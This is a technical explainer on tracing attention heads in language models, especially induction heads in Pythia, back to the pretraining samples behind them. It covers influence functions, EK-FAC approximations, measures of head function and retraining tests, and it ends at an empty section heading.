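# Tracing attention heads to the pretraining data behind them, and testing the causal claim

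## Attention heads, how they form in training, and what it means for data to cause one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It contains attention heads, small components that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some heads have a function that people can describe and measure. The best-known example is the induction head, which copies from earlier text. If the text contains "A B" and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B.

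Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have described many such heads in finished models, but they know much less about which training text produced those heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) try to trace individual heads to particular samples of training text, and then check the result by retraining models with those samples removed or repeated. The conclusions such a trace can support depend on how training works and how a head forms.

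### How training works

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, which start as random numbers and change during training. In pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, the model receives a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The only objective is to lower the average loss, and nothing in the procedure specifies copying or any other skill.

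The gradient gives, for every parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. Training moves each parameter a small distance against the gradient. It does this once per batch, a group of passages whose gradients it averages, and one such update is a training step. In the simplest form:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

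A sample of text affects the model only through its gradient, which is combined with the gradients of the other samples in its batch. The resulting update changes weights that all the earlier training steps have shaped.

Chen and colleagues use Pythia, an open suite of models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs of 143,000 steps, with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about two million tokens per step. The developers saved 154 checkpoints per run. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one step that lets researchers examine a half-trained model later. A random seed fixes the random choices in a run, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. Pythia's training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order, and a "sample" from one run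 may have no exact counterpart in another.

### Inside an attention head

These models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Components in each layer read from that vector and add their results to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the vector at each position into one number per possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

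Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a head through four weight matrices. Write xᵢ for the vector at the current position and xⱼ for the vector at a position it can read from, which may be any earlier one or the current one. The query matrix W_Q turns xᵢ into a query, and the key matrix W_K turns each xⱼ into a key. The dot product of query and key is a matching score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one. To say that a head "attends to" position j means that Aᵢⱼ is large. The value matrix W_V extracts something from each xⱼ, and the output matrix W_O writes the weighted sum back into the residual stream:

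output at i = W_O × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_V xⱼ)

The query and key thus determine where the head reads, and the value and output determine what it writes. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output. One head's matrices are a definite subset of the model's parameters, which makes the head's origins easier to trace. Chen and colleagues use this to study how a training sample affects those parameters alone.

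### The induction circuit

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* as a test text. The phrase "The Dursleys" appears there several times and takes up four tokens, roughly "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the model has read the phrase once and has now reached "urs" for the second time. Predicting "leys" from there takes two heads in different layers.

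At the first occurrence of the name, the previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from "leys" to the token just before it, "urs", and writes information about "urs" into the residual stream at the position of "leys". That position now holds information about both tokens.

The induction head, in the later layer, acts at the second "urs". Its query encodes the current token, "urs". Its keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each earlier position encodes the token before it. The query therefore matches the key at the first "leys", which follows the first "urs". The induction head attends there, and its value and output matrices raise the logit of "leys". If the keys encoded each position's own token instead, the query would match the first "urs", one position too early, and the head would copy "urs" instead of "leys".

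A one-layer model has no earlier head to shift the keys, and Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads never formed in theirs. They then changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key, which supplies the shift directly. With that change, a one-layer model learned to use earlier text to improve its predictions, and deeper models learned to do so sooner than they had without it.

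Induction heads apply a general copying rule rather than storing phrases. Elhage and colleagues ran a small model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which has none of the usual statistics of language, and the heads still attended to the right places. The rule can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues found that once the heads have formed, the model's loss rises at the first "Mrs Potter" in the passage, on the token after "Mrs", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" the previous two times. The rule's generality complicates the search for its origins in the training data. A model can complete the Dursleys' name without having seen it in training, so the text from which it learned to copy could be about anything.

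### An abrupt and early start

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in, which is perhaps 1–2 percent of the way through training for large models. In-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict what comes later, improved in the same window. Before it, the loss at the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards, the gap stayed at about 0.4 nats. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar turning point in the Pythia runs near step 1,000, or about two billion tokens, across model sizes and seeds.

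The number of tokens a model trains on before induction heads form depends on the training setup. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied batch size and context size (the number of tokens in each training passage). The heads formed after fewer steps when either was larger, and an equation in those two quantities closely predicted when they formed (a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts). Adding model size did not significantly improve the prediction. The timing therefore depends partly on how much text each update contains, regardless of what the text says.

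The link between induction heads and in-context learning is less certain than the timing might suggest. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, where deleting the induction heads from a trained model removed almost all of the measured in-context learning. For large models, they call it mainly correlational. They note that something else, such as a general ability to combine the work of several layers, could have arisen at the same moment and produced both the induction heads and the in-context learning. They also had only about 15 points in training to compare for the large models.

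Removing a head from a finished model can show only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. It can't show where the head came from, because it doesn't change the training text.

### Three counterfactuals

Saying that some data caused a head means that the head would have developed differently in a training run with different data. To make this claim usable, we need to specify an outcome, f, measured at a stated step, and a definite change to the data. For an induction head, f might be its prefix-matching score, which measures how much attention the head pays, on repeated random text, to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of change to the data and warn against using an estimate for one as an answer about another.

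*Removal* compares the actual training run with one that never included sample z. The effect is f(weights trained without z) − f(weights trained with z), taken over the randomness of training.

*Reweighting* means multiplying the loss on z by 1 + ε and measuring how fast f changes with ε at ε = 0, which is the derivative df/dε at that point.

*Mixture replacement* changes the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data from w to w′. Its effect on f is f(weights under w′) − f(weights under w).

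Removal amounts to setting ε to −1, so it is tempting to take the slope at zero and extend it as a straight line. That works for simple models with a single best solution, such as regularized logistic regression. It often fails for neural networks, and Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out why. They split the mismatch into five parts and found that three of them dominate:

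- A network retrained from scratch can settle in a different solution from one that continues from the trained weights.
- The calculation of the slope normally includes a damping term for stability, and this in effect holds the weights near their old values.
- Training usually stops before the weights have converged, so a good deal of what changes on retraining comes from the additional training and has nothing to do with z.

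Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions, the usual tool for estimating the slope, accurately estimate something else, which is roughly what happens if z loses weight while the network otherwise stays close to its present predictions. The point about convergence matters a good deal here because anyone who attributes a head during its formation window, the steps in which its score rises, is by design working on a model that is far from finished.

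When training data is redundant, removing one sample can have a very different effect from changing the mixture. Suppose the data includes a thousand repetitive files, and any few hundred of them are enough to teach copying. Removing one file would change nothing, but removing all of them might prevent the head from forming. Adding up the effects of a thousand single removals would therefore give zero, a badly wrong estimate of the group's effect. Real training seems to be somewhat redundant in this way. When Chen and colleagues masked the gradients of a random 95 percent of samples within part of the formation window, the induction score still rose. Yet removing the samples that their method ranked highest, at most a tenth of the total, slowed the head's formation. These findings are compatible because the first concerns whether a head forms at all and the second concerns how soon it forms.

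Changes to the mixture have the opposite weakness. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained repeated token pairs while keeping batch and context size fixed. More repetition gave a steeper rise and a higher final score but did not significantly shift the onset, and no induction heads emerged at the 30 percent setting. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) left the text unchanged but excluded from the loss every position where an earlier token pair already predicted the next token. This excluded 31.7 percent of 41.7 billion training tokens, which shows how repetitive ordinary text is, and the resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads. These experiments make a good case that repetition drives the head, but they cannot identify which documents were responsible in an ordinary run, where repetition is spread over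 nearly all the data.

The answers also depend on the point in training. Matlin and colleagues point out that data which helped form an ability may add little once the ability exists, while other data becomes useful only after its prerequisites are in place. The slope for the same sample could be steep at step 1,000 and nearly flat at step 100,000.

### Resemblance and contribution

A much easier way to connect a head to data is to search a corpus for the passages that activate it most. For an induction head, this would turn up plenty of repeated names and boilerplate. Such passages help in working out what the head does, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that highly activating examples in general explain a component's activity by correlation, not cause. The Dursley passage activates an induction head whether the model was trained on it before the head formed,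 long afterwards, or never.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction for model outputs. A corroborative source supports what the model wrote and need not have been in the training data, while a contributive source is training text that influenced the model to write it.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared sentences that state a fact with sentences that make a model more likely to predict it, using 5,415 factual prompts and a model with 8 billion parameters. A standard keyword search was better than their gradient-based method at finding sentences that state the fact. They then gave the finished model one extra training step on each retrieved sentence and measured the change in the probability of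 the correct answer. Sentences from the keyword search raised that probability by 0.41 percent on average, and sentences already annotated as stating the fact raised it by 0.52 percent. Sentences from the gradient-based method raised it by 0.90 percent, although many of them did not contain the fact and, for instance, only mentioned one of the names involved.

This evidence concerns facts and one more step at the end of training, so it does not cover heads or the steps in which an ability first formed. The gap also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer. Still, the evidence shows that the text a person would pick as the obvious source need not be the text that changes the weights most.

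For induction heads, the data that activates a head overlaps with the data that appears to cause it to form. The samples Chen and colleagues rank highest include XML with recurring tags, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless repeated characters, the sort of text that activates induction heads. This overlap makes the ranking believable, but outperforming randomly chosen text is a weak test of it, since a simple search for repetition might have outperformed random text too.

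## Choosing the head and dating its formation

To trace a head to its training data, researchers need to measure how well the head performs its function and find when in training it began to do so. They use the measurement to choose which head to study and to check whether an intervention changed it. They use the date to narrow the search, as Chen and colleagues do by ranking only training samples from around the steps in which the head formed.

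### Measuring a head

The usual measure for induction heads is the prefix-matching score. Researchers compute it on N random tokens repeated once and average over the second copy. In the form given in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026):

score = 1/(N − 1) × Σ A(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here A(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In the sequence 7 3 9 5 7 3 9 5, N is 4 and the sum covers positions 5, 6 and 7. Position 5 holds the second 7. The first 7 was followed by the 3 at position 2, so the head should attend to position 2, and the first term is A(5, 2). The other two terms are A(6, 3) and A(7, 4). If the three weights are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 1.5/3 = 0.5. Aoyama and colleagues also count the last position, whose target is the start of the second copy, and divide by N. If A(8, 5) is 0.3, their score is 1.8/4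 = 0.45.

A head that spread its attention evenly would still score about 0.17 on this sequence, because the three weights would be 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7. Longer sequences lower that baseline. Even attention scores about 0.09 on a repeated sequence of 8 tokens and 0.03 on one of 20, the shortest and longest lengths among Chen and colleagues' 100 test sequences. With the 50 tokens that Aoyama and colleagues normally use, it scores about 0.01. A score of 0.1 can therefore be close to chance in one study and show a clear preference in another. For models that could read only 4, 8 or 16 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a score had to reach 0.72, 0.35 or 0.16, respectively, to stand out from chance.

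The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not what it outputs. A head could attend to the right token every time and still add nothing useful to the prediction. For this reason, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) treats the score as a proxy and calls the heads selected this way "behavioural" induction heads.

Direct logit contribution measures the head's writing by taking the dot product of its output with the column of the model's final matrix that produces the correct token's logit. At position 5 in the example, it is the amount the head directly adds to the logit of 3. Chen and colleagues use this quantity as their probe function, the target of their attribution. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so Aoyama and colleagues center the contributions before comparing the contribution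 to the correct token with those to the other tokens in the sequence. Direct contribution leaves out the head's effects through later layers.

Prefix-matching scores and logit contributions usually rise together, but Aoyama and colleagues found exceptions in models trained on artificial text. Some models trained on the most repetitive text had very high prefix-matching scores but only moderate logit contributions. Others showed the reverse after training on text in which each token was sampled independently of the previous one, and the cause is still unclear.

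A more direct test is to set the head's output to zero, which researchers call zero-ablation, and measure how far the correct token's logit drops:

drop = logit with the head intact − logit with the head's output at zero

Chen and colleagues measure how much the correct token's logit drops when they remove a head's output. Their prompts contain three random tokens A B C, then a gap, then A B, so that C is the right answer. The drop includes effects that pass through later layers. It also includes any change in where later heads attend, which can hide or exaggerate the head's own contribution. Olsson and colleagues avoid these attention changes by holding every attention pattern at its original values while removing the head's output. Even then, the logits of wrong answers may fall too, in which case the model loses less confidence than the drop suggests. The log-probability of the correct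 token accounts for this.

Recall accuracy is the share of positions in the second copy where the model's top prediction is correct, so a model that predicts the 3 and the 9 but misses the 5 scores two out of three. Because it measures the whole model, it can't show which head is responsible. It also doesn't register improvement unless the correct token reaches first place, so the token could move from rank 50,257 to rank 2 with no gain in accuracy. In one of the runs by Aoyama and colleagues, with a batch size of 512, the model appeared from its accuracy to have failed to learn the task, although the average rank of the correct token had improved abruptly. Average rank is therefore better for following a model through training.

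### Confirming that the head does the job

A high score makes a head a candidate, and ablation is the standard way to confirm it. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined how far ablation evidence can be trusted, using GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Huang generated 200 examples of a task in which the model completes a repeated list of four common words. Half were used to pick the five heads whose removal reduced performance most, and the other half to measure the effect of removing those heads. Simple addition problems served as a comparison task.

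GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them. Code that ablates a head should zero its output before this multiplication. Zeroing part of the result afterward removes a little of many heads' output instead of all of one head's. Huang found this mistake in existing code. The resulting effects had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

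Accuracy was also a poor measure when it was near 0 or 100 percent. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of the copying examples right, so its confidence could drop a lot without changing many answers. It got none of the additions right, so its accuracy on them could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can still change in both cases.

To see what removing any head would do, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen five, excluding the chosen heads.

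| Heads removed | Average loss in log-probability (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The range for the chosen heads is a 95 percent confidence interval, and the other ranges cover the middle 90 percent of draws. No control draw matched the chosen heads. The layer-matched control matters because a layer can be important for reasons unrelated to copying.

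The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Removing them hurt copying 0.139 nats more than addition, but about 8 percent of random sets of heads showed a gap at least that large. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27 percent of random sets equaled it. DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, did show a clear difference between the tasks.

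Three of the five heads are in the first layer, where an induction head can't work because no previous-token head comes before it. Those three must matter to copying for some other reason, and Huang does not claim that any of the five performs induction. A large ablation effect shows that the task depends on a head, but not what the head does. It makes sense to choose the head by its prefix-matching score first, then check that removing it hurts copying on new examples, compared with layer-matched controls.

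Zero is also an unusual value for a head's output, so part of the damage may come from giving later layers values that never occurred in training. Huang did not try replacing the output with its average over many inputs, which is less disruptive.

A small effect from removing a head can also mislead. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers to label an image by copying the label of a matching example. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other head in its layer had almost no effect. Keeping only the strongest head gave about 98 percent accuracy, but so did keeping all the others without it. Removing heads one at a time would have suggested that most of them did nothing. Turning off all but one head in the layer shows what that head can do by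 itself.

A similar problem appears in Mamba-2, a type of language model that carries a compressed running memory instead of attending to earlier tokens. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) selected the components that responded most strongly to the start of a text. Removing a second set, which shared only 13 of 254 components with the first, had at least as large an effect as removing the first. This is a reason not to assume that a score has found all the responsible components, but it isn't evidence about induction heads, because they did not see a comparable pattern in Pythia's attention heads.

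### Finding the formation window

Chen and colleagues start the formation window where the head's score leaves its noise floor, at about 0.1, and end it where the score reaches a working level of 0.4 to 0.5. In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, the score rose steeply between about steps 1,200 and 2,000 and then fluctuated. They chose one induction head and one previous-token head in each of four models and searched these steps (layers and heads count from zero):

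| Model | Induction head | Steps searched | Previous-token head | Steps searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | Layer 3, head 3 | 1,000–1,999 | Layer 2, head 2 | 0–1,199 |
| 31M | Layer 4, head 3 | 0–1,199 | Layer 3, head 0 | 0–1,099 |
| 70M | Layer 4, head 3 | 0–999 | Layer 3, head 3 | 0–899 |
| 160M | Layer 5, head 10 | 0–799 | Layer 4, head 10 | 0–699 |

In each model, the previous-token head is one layer before the induction head and its search ends sooner, which fits its role of providing input to the induction head. Most of the searches begin at step 0, so they also include steps before the score started to rise.

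Fixed thresholds are easy to apply but suit some models better than others. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, the unaltered 70M model reached only 0.304 by the end of the training interval, below the threshold meant to mark a working head.

Another option is to date the head's formation from its score curve. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the score, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and take the breakpoint between the first two as the moment the head emerges. The slope of the middle segment gives the speed of the rise. Other researchers have used the steepest point of the curve or the first step at which the score passes a threshold.

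The choice between a threshold and a breakpoint affects what an intervention appears to do. Suppose a head's score starts rising from 0.1 at step 1,000 and gains 0.05 every 100 steps, reaching 0.4 at step 1,600. If an intervention halves the rate, the score reaches 0.4 at step 2,200. A threshold of 0.4 would then date the head's formation 600 steps later, even though it began at the same step. A breakpoint marks where the rise begins and a slope measures its rate, so together they distinguish a late start from a slow rise. The breakpoint still varies by chance. Across three random seeds in six training setups, its standard deviation was roughly 2 to 16 percent of the emergence step.

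Either method needs checkpoints from the right part of training, and public ones are often too late or too far apart. OLMo, another open model family, has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. By the first one, the model has already trained on about 4 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues judged that its induction heads had probably formed by then. Pythia was the only public family they considered usable. Its early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. These are enough to date the formation roughly, but the 14M model's whole rise falls between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the public checkpoints don't show its shape.

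Chen and colleagues therefore retrained the four Pythia models from scratch, with the official settings and data order, and saved checkpoints much more often during the formation windows. All their experiments took about 800 GPU-hours, which is practical for models this small but would not be for a large one. Aoyama and colleagues, who did not know in advance when heads would form, saved 30 checkpoints per model, closely spaced at first and further apart later. One way to save fewer checkpoints is to do a first run on such a schedule, find when the head's score rises, and save densely only around that point in a second run. Batch size and context size largely predict when the head forms, so they should stay the same in both runs.

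### Why one head is a risky outcome

Chen and colleagues mostly report the strongest induction head in each model. This worked well in the 14M model, which has 24 heads. When they changed the training data, no head's score moved by more than about 0.1, most scores moved in the same direction, and the induction heads remained induction heads. The changes were less consistent in the 160M model, which has 144 heads. One head's score fell by 0.26 and it stopped acting as an induction head, while other heads grew stronger.

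Measuring only the strongest head may greatly overstate the damage an intervention does to the model. Suppose three heads score 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10 in the original run and 0.24, 0.38 and 0.18 after an intervention. The first head's score has fallen by about half, but the total is still 0.80, and the model may copy as well as before.

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models can redistribute the job among spare heads, but leave the question open. Chance may also affect which head does the job. When Singh and colleagues disabled all but one head in the second layer throughout training, every head they tried could learn the task alone, though later than the full model did. If many heads can do the job, a small change early in training could determine which one does. Comparing several unaltered runs would show how often the job moves to a different head without any intervention.

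The same thing happens within a single run. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the heads that Pythia models use to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Individual heads joined and left the group during training, but measures of the overall method stayed stable once it had formed.

A study should therefore name its target head before the intervention, then report the scores of all heads and a measure of the whole model, such as the average rank of the correct token on repeated sequences. If both the target head and the model get worse, the intervention probably affected induction in general. If only the head gets worse, other heads are probably doing the copying instead, and a claim about where the model's copying ability came from would need other evidence.

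Comparing runs with different seeds raises the further problem that a head's number means nothing outside its own run. Layer 3, head 3 in one run may do the work of layer 3, head 1 in another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, match heads by their behavior:

1. Run both models on the same prompts and record each head's attention weights.
2. For each pair of heads, compute the cosine similarity of their weights on every prompt. It equals 1 when the two patterns are identical.
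3. Average over the prompts, and match each head in one model to the most similar head in the other, either within the same layer or across all layers.

The quality of the match depends on the head's layer. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In models of 8 and 12 layers, Bali and colleagues found the least consistent layer between about 40 and 80 percent of the way through the model. The induction head that Chen and colleagues chose in the 12-layer 160M model is halfway through, within that range. Matches also got worse as prompts got longer. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads more consistent in the deeper models with almost no change in performance.

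For induction heads, the prompts should include repeated random sequences, because without repetition the method would compare heads that have nothing to copy. Two heads in one run can match the same head in another. When that happens, or when the best match is poor, it is safer to compare the runs by their highest prefix-matching scores and by how well the whole model copies.

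## Scoring training samples by their influence on one head

The training steps that Chen and colleagues examined for the 14M model's induction head included 1,024,000 samples. Testing each sample by removing it would take about a million retraining runs. They avoid this with an influence function, a formula that uses gradients to estimate how an outcome would change if one sample had slightly more weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA) modifies the formula to measure the effect on a single head.

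### Deriving the score

The standard derivation assumes a model that has finished training. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training samples when the weights are θ, and let θ* be the weights that minimize it. At the minimum, the gradient ∇J(θ*) is zero. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Give one sample z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At the new minimum, ∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.
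2. Find how far the minimum has moved. Near θ*, the gradient of J is approximately H(θ − θ*). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Substituting this into the first equation gives θ − θ* ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).
3. Apply the chain rule to get from the weights to the outcome f:

influence of z on f = df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

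The inverse Hessian accounts for the effect of the other samples. Where J curves steeply, even a small move raises the loss on the rest of the data, so the minimum shifts only a little.

A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates the formula and its limits. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 3, and the curvature is 1. The gradient on the sample 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula gives a rate of 3 for the increase in θ as this sample gains weight. Removing the sample means setting ε to −1/3, because each sample makes up a third of the average. The formula then predicts that θ falls to 2, but the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The predicted drop is in the right direction but too small, because the rate increases as the sample loses weight.

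### Which sign means "helpful"

Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores, so it is easy to rank samples backwards. Koh and Liang's formula gives the effect of adding weight to a training sample. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, drop the minus sign so that the score estimates the effect of removing the sample. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) also uses a removal convention. The sign's meaning also depends on the outcome being measured, since an increase is bad for test loss but good for a skill.

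| Outcome f | Change to the sample | A positive score means that the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | More weight | Hurts |
| Test loss | Removal | Helps |
| Skill | More weight | Helps |
| Skill | Removal | Hurts |

Chen and colleagues score each sample by how much a measure of the head's skill would rise if the sample were given more weight in training, so the samples with the largest positive scores should help the head most. Code written for test losses may use the opposite sign, and someone who puts a skill measure into it without checking could end up removing the samples that hinder the head. To check the sign, one can move the model's parameters a short distance along −H⁻¹∇L(z) for a few high-scoring samples and confirm that the skill improves.

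### Two changes for a single head

MDA's first change is to the outcome. The usual choice of f is the loss on a test passage, which reflects everything the model does. Chen and colleagues replace it with a probe function, which measures how well the chosen head does its job on artificial text. Their second change is to compute both gradients and the curvature for the head's own weights only:

MDA score of z = −∇f_probeᵀ Ĥ⁻¹ ∇L(z)

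Ĥ approximates the Hessian for those weights. L(z) is still the whole model's ordinary next-token loss on the training sample. A sample scores highly if lowering that loss would move the head's weights in a direction that also raises the probe's value.

Suppose a head has two weights, with curvatures 4 and 1, and the probe's gradient is (1, 1). Increasing either weight then improves the head equally.

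| Sample | Loss gradient | Shift in the weights, −H⁻¹∇L | Score | Score without curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (2, −1) | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −1 |

Without the curvature term, A looks twice as useful as B, and C looks harmful. Including the term ranks B first and gives C the same score as A. Sample A pushes hard on the first weight, but the rest of the training data keeps that weight from moving much. That also limits the damage from sample C, which pushes the first weight the wrong way, and C's helpful push on the freer second weight outweighs that damage.

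### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. In the 14M model, each of a head's four matrices has 4,096 weights. The query and key matrices together have 8,192, which gives a Hessian of about 67 million entries. For a head in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the corresponding figure is about 1.1 trillion. Chen and colleagues therefore use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It simplifies the Hessian in four stages:

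1. *Gauss–Newton.* Treat the network's outputs as if they changed in straight lines with the weights, and keep only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the usual next-token loss, the resulting matrix never has negative curvature.
2. *Blocks.* Ignore interactions between different groups of weights, so that each group has its own smaller matrix to invert.
3. *K-FAC.* For a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, the gradient for each weight is one entry of x times one entry of g, the gradient at the layer's output. Assume that x and g vary independently. Two much smaller matrices, A for the inputs and S for the output gradients, then stand in for the full block, and inverting them separately is cheap.
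4. *Eigenvalue correction.* Keep the directions that K-FAC produces, but measure the curvature along each one from the gradients of real samples.

The last stage corrects an error that can come from assuming a weight's input and output gradient are independent. Suppose each is 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. Their squares each average 2, and K-FAC multiplies these averages to estimate a curvature of 4. But the product of the squares actually averages 8 if the input and gradient are nonzero on the same tokens, and 0 if they are nonzero on different ones.

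Attention depends on the product of a query and a key, so the effect of changing either the query or the key matrix depends on the other. Chen and colleagues therefore stack the two matrices and treat them as one layer, which works because both read the same input. The matrix S then records how the query and key gradients vary together. Multiplying the two matrices would represent their interaction more directly, but attention scores are quadratic in the underlying weights, and K-FAC applies only to linear layers. The value and output matrices get separate blocks. For an induction head, the final score is the sum of the query-key, value and output scores, which assumes that the remaining interactions are negligible.

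Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each simplification reduces the accuracy of influence scores. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, then retrained them on many random subsets of the data. They predicted each result by adding up the influence scores of the samples in the subset. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results, called the linear datamodeling score, was their measure of accuracy. This took about 5,000 retraining runs per setting.

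The full Hessian generally did best, followed by Gauss–Newton, its block version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Which simplification lost the most accuracy depended on the stage of training. After 10 passes through the data, switching from the Hessian to Gauss–Newton caused about 72 percent of the accuracy loss between the full Hessian and K-FAC. Its share fell to 19 percent after 100 passes and 5 percent after 1,000. This is a concern for MDA, which scores samples early in training. However, the networks tested had eight layers and no attention, so the size of the problem in a language model is unknown.

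### Probes for the two kinds of head

For an induction head, the probe measures the head's direct logit contribution to the tokens it should copy. Chen and colleagues use sequences that repeat a random block of tokens. At each position where the current token has appeared before, the target is the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. They sum the head's contributions to all the targets in each sequence, then average the sums over sequences.

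This probe covers both where the head attends and what it writes. But unlike the centered measure that Aoyama and colleagues use, it doesn't compare the target's logit with the others, so a sample that led the head to raise many logits at once could score well.

For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention from each position to the one before it, measured on sequences of random tokens so that attention to particular words doesn't raise the average. Chen and colleagues compute the influence score only for the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends.

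Chen and colleagues also tried an attention-only probe on an induction head, using the prefix-matching score as the target. A head's value and output matrices don't affect its own attention, so their gradients for this probe are zero and they drop out of the calculation. When the top-ranked samples were added to training, those chosen with the attention-only probe strengthened the head less than those chosen with the full probe. This happened even though they tracked the head by its prefix-matching score, which the attention-only probe targets. They conclude that the value and output matrices help identify the data that builds an induction head.

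### The calculation and its cost

For one head, the full procedure is:

1. Estimate the curvature for the head's weights on a subset of the training data.
2. Compute the gradient of the probe with respect to the same weights.
3. Multiply this gradient by the inverse curvature to get a single vector, v.
4. For each training sample, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights, take its dot product with v, and reverse the sign.
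5. Sort the samples from the highest score to the lowest.

The multiplication in step 3 happens only once, so most of the computation goes into calculating a gradient for every sample. Different machines can process samples in parallel. Researchers can apply the procedure to other parts of a model by choosing a new probe and new weights. For a single neuron, for example, the probe could be its activation on text that should trigger it, and the weights would be those that feed into and out of it.

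Chen and colleagues report the following costs on Nvidia A100 processors:

| Model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 11.6 |
| Pythia-31M | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 47.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 384 |

The largest model has about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the calculation took only about 33 times as long. This comparison is rough because the number of samples varied, even among the Pythia models, from 819,200 to 1,228,800. Checking scores by retraining can take far more compute than calculating them. The retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

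The scores are very uneven. In the 14M model, the top 10 percent of samples with positive scores accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. When Chen and colleagues repeated the ranking with different random seeds, the top samples stayed largely the same. This consistency does not rule out an error in the formula itself, which would affect every run.

### A model that is still training

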